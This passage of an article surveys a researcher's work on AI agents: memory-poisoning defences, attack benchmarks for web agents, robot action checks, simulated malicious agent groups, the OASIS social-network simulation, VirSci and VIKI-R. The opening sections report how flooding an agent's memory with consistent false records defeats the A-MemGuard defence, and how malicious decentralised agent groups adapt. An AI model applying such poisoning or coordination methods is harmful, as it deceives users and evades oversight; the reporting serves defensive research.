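The defence's effect on accuracy without an attack varied. On health records, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and from 48.9% to 39.2% in another, but changed by less than two points in the other two. On general questions, it rose in three of the four configurations. The paper's description of the loss as "minimal" does not fit the two large drops, although the other defences all did worse on average.

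Retrieving more records made the vote more reliable. In one health-record test, retrieving eight records instead of four reduced final attack success from 36.2% to 4.3% and raised accuracy slightly. However, the agent has to reason through each record separately, so using eight records about doubles that work.

A-MemGuard depends on false records being in the minority, and Wei and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add only a few. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when false records are numerous and consistent enough to become the consensus.

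### Web agents, robots and groups of agents

Other projects tested agents that had no special protection. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025), on which Yin was a middle author, tested nine models on 330 adversarial tasks across six simulated websites. Averaged over six types of attack, the attacks' success rate ranged from 28% to 67% depending on the model. The two models trained specifically to operate screen interfaces had the lowest averages, but the most effective type of attack still succeeded at least 77% of the time against every model.

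*RoboSafe* (2025), from researchers at Beihang University, the University of Sydney and four other institutions, checks a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Yin's publication list omits the paper, so Yin's role is unclear. In a simulated home, RoboSafe cut the share of hazardous instructions that agents completed from 84% to 5%, while success on safe tasks fell from 96% to 89%. It did less well on long tasks in which the order of actions mattered, where agents produced a safe plan 37% of the time, up from 10%.

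Yin was also a middle author of *Are We There Yet?* (2024), a paper on the risks of using language models to review scientific papers. The Washington Post covered the study in July 2025 in an article about how such reviews could change peer review.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), with Yin again a middle author, simulated malicious groups of agents. Decentralised groups did more damage than centrally controlled ones. Ren and colleagues attributed this to the decentralised groups' greater autonomy, which let them adapt their strategies, and called for better detection and countermeasures.

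In June 2026 Yin co-organised a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the sixth in its series, at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Its theme was the safety of vision-language agents, which take actions based on images and text.

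## Oxford, groups of AI agents and automated science, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, much of Yin's research has been about what AI agents do in groups. OASIS, one of the first papers on this subject, was an early collaboration with Philip Torr, the Oxford professor who later became Yin's adviser.

### OASIS

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2024) presents a simulated social network whose users are language models. Yin was one of three corresponding authors, along with Jing Shao and Guohao Li of Oxford.

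Social scientists have long used agent-based models, in which many simple agents follow fixed rules, to study things they can't easily experiment on, such as the spread of a rumour. A language model can instead read a post and react to it in character. Most earlier simulations of this kind had a thousand agents or fewer, and each dealt with one particular situation. OASIS can imitate either X or Reddit, with up to a million agents:

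1. Each agent receives a name, a self-description and some past posts. These come from real accounts or from a language model.
2. A clock advances three minutes at a time. Every agent has 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which determine how likely it is to be active.
3. A recommender system picks posts for each active agent. In the X version, it combines popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts from strangers that match its interests.
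4. The language model chooses from up to 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, following someone or doing nothing, and gives its reasons.
5. A database records the action, which can change what other agents see next.

The Reddit version ranks posts with a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

score = log₁₀( max(|u − d|, 1) ) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a net score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 10 ranks equally with a post that has a net score of 100 but is 12.5 hours older.

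To see how realistic the simulation was, the team recreated the spread of 198 real posts on X, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulation was off by about 30% on average. It showed no clear bias in how many users took part or how widely a post spread at once, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suspected that their recommender system and user profiles were too simple. They acknowledged that averaging over many posts can hide errors, because overestimates for some posts cancel out underestimates for others.

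Agents differed from people most clearly in their reaction to dislikes. The team followed the design of a 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues, using 116,932 Reddit comments that began with one like, one dislike or neither. Comments that began with a like ended up with similar scores from agents and people. When a comment began with a dislike, people tended to make up for it with likes, while agents followed the dislike. This herding was sometimes useful, because an initial dislike led agents to disagree more in the comments when posts contained false statements. The effect was absent with 100 agents and clear with 10,000.

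Another experiment studied group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme as they talk. The team asked 196 agents, based on real X users with many followers, whether a writer should risk attempting a great novel or carry on writing ordinary ones. The team prompted the agents to start with cautious views. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated their advice as more cautious after the discussion, especially when the agents used a version of Llama 3 without safety guardrails. That resembles polarisation in people, but the experiment had no human group for comparison and covered only one question.

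Only one experiment used a million agents. One account posted four true news stories and an invented version of each. The simulation ran for 60 steps, which took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors. For all four stories, more of the agents' later posts resembled the false version than the true one. Four pairs are too few to show that falsehood caused this, since the invented versions may have been more striking.

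Of the million agents, ordinary ones had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of these would never have done anything. This is partly how OASIS reaches its scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that not all its agents are active all the time, and that some of their actions do not require a call to a language model.

The 2025 study of malicious groups of agents started from OASIS. Ren and colleagues found the OASIS agents short-sighted, with little ability to reflect or learn from feedback. They added shared channels and a group memory so that the agents could coordinate.

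In December 2024 Yin gave the talk "Building AI Society with Foundation-Model Agents" at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. OASIS appeared at the same workshop. Yin, Shao and three others then wrote a three-page comment for *Physics of Life Reviews* (2025) on language models in agent-based modelling, in response to another team's article.

### Posts at Oxford and visits to Stanford and Princeton

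Torr advised Yin in both Oxford posts, the visiting fellowship that began in April 2025 and the postdoc that began in March 2026. Yin lists the subject of both as AI scientists, which are systems of AI agents, sometimes with robots, that carry out parts of research such as forming hypotheses and running experiments.

By May 2026 Yin was also visiting the laboratories of Le Cong at Stanford and Mengdi Wang at Princeton. Yin's homepage gives no dates for these visits. Cong and Wang had already worked together on *CRISPR-GPT* (2024), an agent that designs gene-editing experiments.

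### VirSci

Before moving to Oxford, Yin had worked on VirSci (Virtual Scientists), a team of AI agents that discuss and propose research ideas. In *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2024) described how the system works and tested whether a team produces better ideas than a single agent. Yin and Torr were middle authors, and Nanqing Dong and Shixiang Tang of Shanghai AI Laboratory were the corresponding authors.

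Each agent has the publication record of a real scientist, with the name hidden. The team works through five steps:

1. The system picks a leader at random, who invites collaborators. The chance of an invitation is proportional to the number of times two scientists have worked together, plus one. Someone with four past collaborations is therefore five times as likely to receive an invitation as a stranger.
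2. The agents agree on a topic. They can consult scientists outside the team, and any member who isn't interested can leave.
3. They take turns to suggest ideas or improve earlier ones, with a plan for an experiment and a rating of their own confidence. The system keeps the three ideas with the highest confidence.
4. Each agent compares the three ideas with existing papers and votes for the most novel, without seeing the earlier discussion.
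5. The leader drafts an abstract for the winning idea, and the others revise it in turn.

Novelty is hard to measure, so Su and colleagues built a score from papers published before and after a chosen date. The system's agents could look up only the earlier papers. The score is

novelty = (distance from earlier papers × citations of similar later papers) / distance from later papers

The distances measure how much the texts differ in meaning, using the five most similar papers in each group. An abstract scores higher if it is unlike past work but close to later work, particularly highly cited later work. Halving its distance from the later papers would double its score.

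The score has two problems. An idea on a fashionable subject is likely to resemble highly cited papers whether or not it is any good. The language models had also been trained on text from the later period, so an agent might score well by repeating work that researchers had already done. Su and colleagues acknowledged the second problem but argued that it did not invalidate their experiments. When human experts rated 200 of the abstracts, their ratings correlated moderately with the score, at 0.52, which means the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

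The experts' ratings are better evidence. The table shows their average novelty ratings for VirSci, the earlier multi-agent system HypoGen, and the single-agent system AI Scientist.

| Language model behind the agents | HypoGen | AI Scientist | VirSci |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.78 | 4.94 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.57 | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 3.66 | 4.08 |

VirSci came first with every model, and the experts also rated its ideas more feasible and more likely to be effective. But the choice of language model mattered more than teamwork. With GPT-4o, VirSci scored 0.30 points higher than AI Scientist, while switching VirSci from the larger Llama model to GPT-4o raised its score by 1.06. A single GPT-4o agent's ideas were more novel than those of a team of Llama agents.

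The novelty score peaked with teams of eight agents and about five rounds of discussion, and teams did best when half the members had not worked together before. Su and colleagues attributed the decline in longer discussions to "fatigue and reduced engagement", though this explanation seems to suit people better than language models. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in a narrow range. Agents that all use the same model could easily share its tendencies, which may limit what extra agents can add.

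The larger limitation is that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The experts rated only abstracts, partly to save computing, and an abstract can sound novel and feasible even if the idea would fail in practice. Su and colleagues warned that VirSci could produce plausible but false claims, favour well-established fields and help people write fraudulent papers.

In July 2025, Nature published *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?* (Jones, 2025), a feature that discussed VirSci in two short passages, including one on Dong's finding about team size. It did not name Yin. Kyle Swanson, who built a similar system called the Virtual Lab at Stanford, told Jones that more than three specialists often just produced "wasted text".

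Other systems in the feature had gone further than VirSci, because people had tested some of their ideas in a laboratory. The Virtual Lab had designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and two bound to the coronavirus variant they targeted. Google's co-scientist had suggested three drugs for liver fibrosis, and two showed promise in a laboratory model of the human liver, though other liver researchers told Jones the suggestions were not very original.

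Nature published a paper on Google's system in May 2026, together with one on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia (2026), Robin proposed drug candidates that nobody had previously suggested for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The candidates still needed preclinical and clinical testing.

### VIKI-R

Unlike VirSci's agents, which only had to talk to each other, robots that share a task also have to account for each other's physical limits. A humanoid might be able to wash an apple but need a taller robot to get it from a high cupboard. *VIKI-R* (Kang, Song and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a benchmark for this kind of cooperation and a method of training a model for it. Yin was one of three corresponding authors, with Lei Bai and Yiran Qin, the first author of MP5.

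The benchmark has 23,737 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, with six types of robot. It tests whether a model can choose suitable robots for a job, write a plan that gives each robot its actions in order, and predict the robots' paths from a picture taken by one of them. GPT-4o generated most of the answers for the first two skills, with automatic checks. People checked the choices of robots and drew the paths by hand.

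Training has two stages. In the first, a multimodal model from the Qwen2.5-VL family learns from a small set of examples that include written reasoning. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. For each task the model writes several answers, and the system calculates how much better or worse each one is than the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

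Suppose one plan out of four works and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful plan has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes the successful plan more likely and the others less likely. If all four plans fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about planning from them.

The table shows the results for the version with 7 billion parameters. Higher is better except in the last column.

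| Model | Choosing robots (%) | Planning, familiar tasks (%) | Planning, unfamiliar tasks (%) | Error in predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 22.6 | 10.0 | 115.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 504.6 |
| Qwen before training | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen trained on answers alone | 72.2 | 96.9 | 25.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning alone | 93.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 82.7 |
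| VIKI-R, both stages | 93.0 | 95.2 | 33.3 | 77.8 |

VIKI-R easily beat GPT-4o and Gemini, but those two models had no training on the benchmark, so the last three rows are a more useful comparison. Reinforcement learning alone was enough for choosing robots, since the untrained model sometimes chose correctly, but it failed completely at planning because the untrained model produced almost no successful plans to learn from. Training on answers alone worked slightly better than VIKI-R on familiar planning tasks. VIKI-R's main advantage was on unfamiliar ones, though it still failed two-thirds of them.

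A plan earned a reward only if it would work and was no longer than the reference plan. Accuracy on a set of difficult familiar tasks was 96% with the length limit and 8% without it. This gap exaggerates the limit's benefit, because the test also counts overlong plans as wrong. Plans written without the limit averaged about two steps too long, so some of them may well have worked.

Human experts chose the right robots 98% of the time and made successful plans 96.5% of the time, while VIKI-R averaged 69.3% for planning. Kang and colleagues called its abilities "human-comparable", which is reasonable for choosing robots but not for planning. They also tested models on 100 tasks with physical robots, where the models only had to choose which robots to use. Gemini did best, at 28%, but the team did not test VIKI-R on these tasks.

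### Agentic reinforcement learning

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2025) surveys more than 500 works on training language models to act as agents. Yin was the corresponding author. The survey's central distinction is between training a model to give one good response and training it to act well over many steps. In the first case, the model sees a prompt, writes a response and receives a reward, and the episode is over. In agentic reinforcement learning, each action can change the situation, the agent sees only part of that situation, and training aims for the highest total

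r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts as 0.81.

By this definition, VIKI-R's training would not really count as agentic, even though the model plans for robots, because it writes the whole plan at once and receives its reward without seeing what happens when the robots act. Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for human values, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, outside the survey's main scope.

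### Research aims and current role

According to Yin's homepage, this research aims to develop general-purpose agents that can work in both physical and virtual environments, with more autonomy, adaptability and coordination. The main application is a "General AI Scientist" for the natural and social sciences, which would find problems, form hypotheses and run simulations or experiments by itself. The statement is only two paragraphs long and does not mention safety, but Yin's work on agent safety continued into 2026.

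Yin has also worked on the laboratory side of this plan. Yin was a middle author of *LabUtopia* (2025), a simulated laboratory for training and testing robots, and helped organise an October 2025 competition for models that could serve as the basis of an AI scientist.

The homepage lists an invited talk and a panel at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026. The talk was titled "Agents and World Models in Wet Lab". A world model predicts how an environment will change, and a wet lab is a laboratory where people handle chemicals or biological samples. The panel was on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help build better ones. There does not seem to be a public record of what Yin said at either.

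In May 2026 Yin's homepage listed the Oxford postdoc as current and said that Yin was looking for an academic post that year. Yin does not seem to have announced one since. On 2 December 2026 Torr Vision, the website of Torr's research group, did not list Yin as a former member. Yin was therefore probably still at Oxford, though such lists are often out of date.
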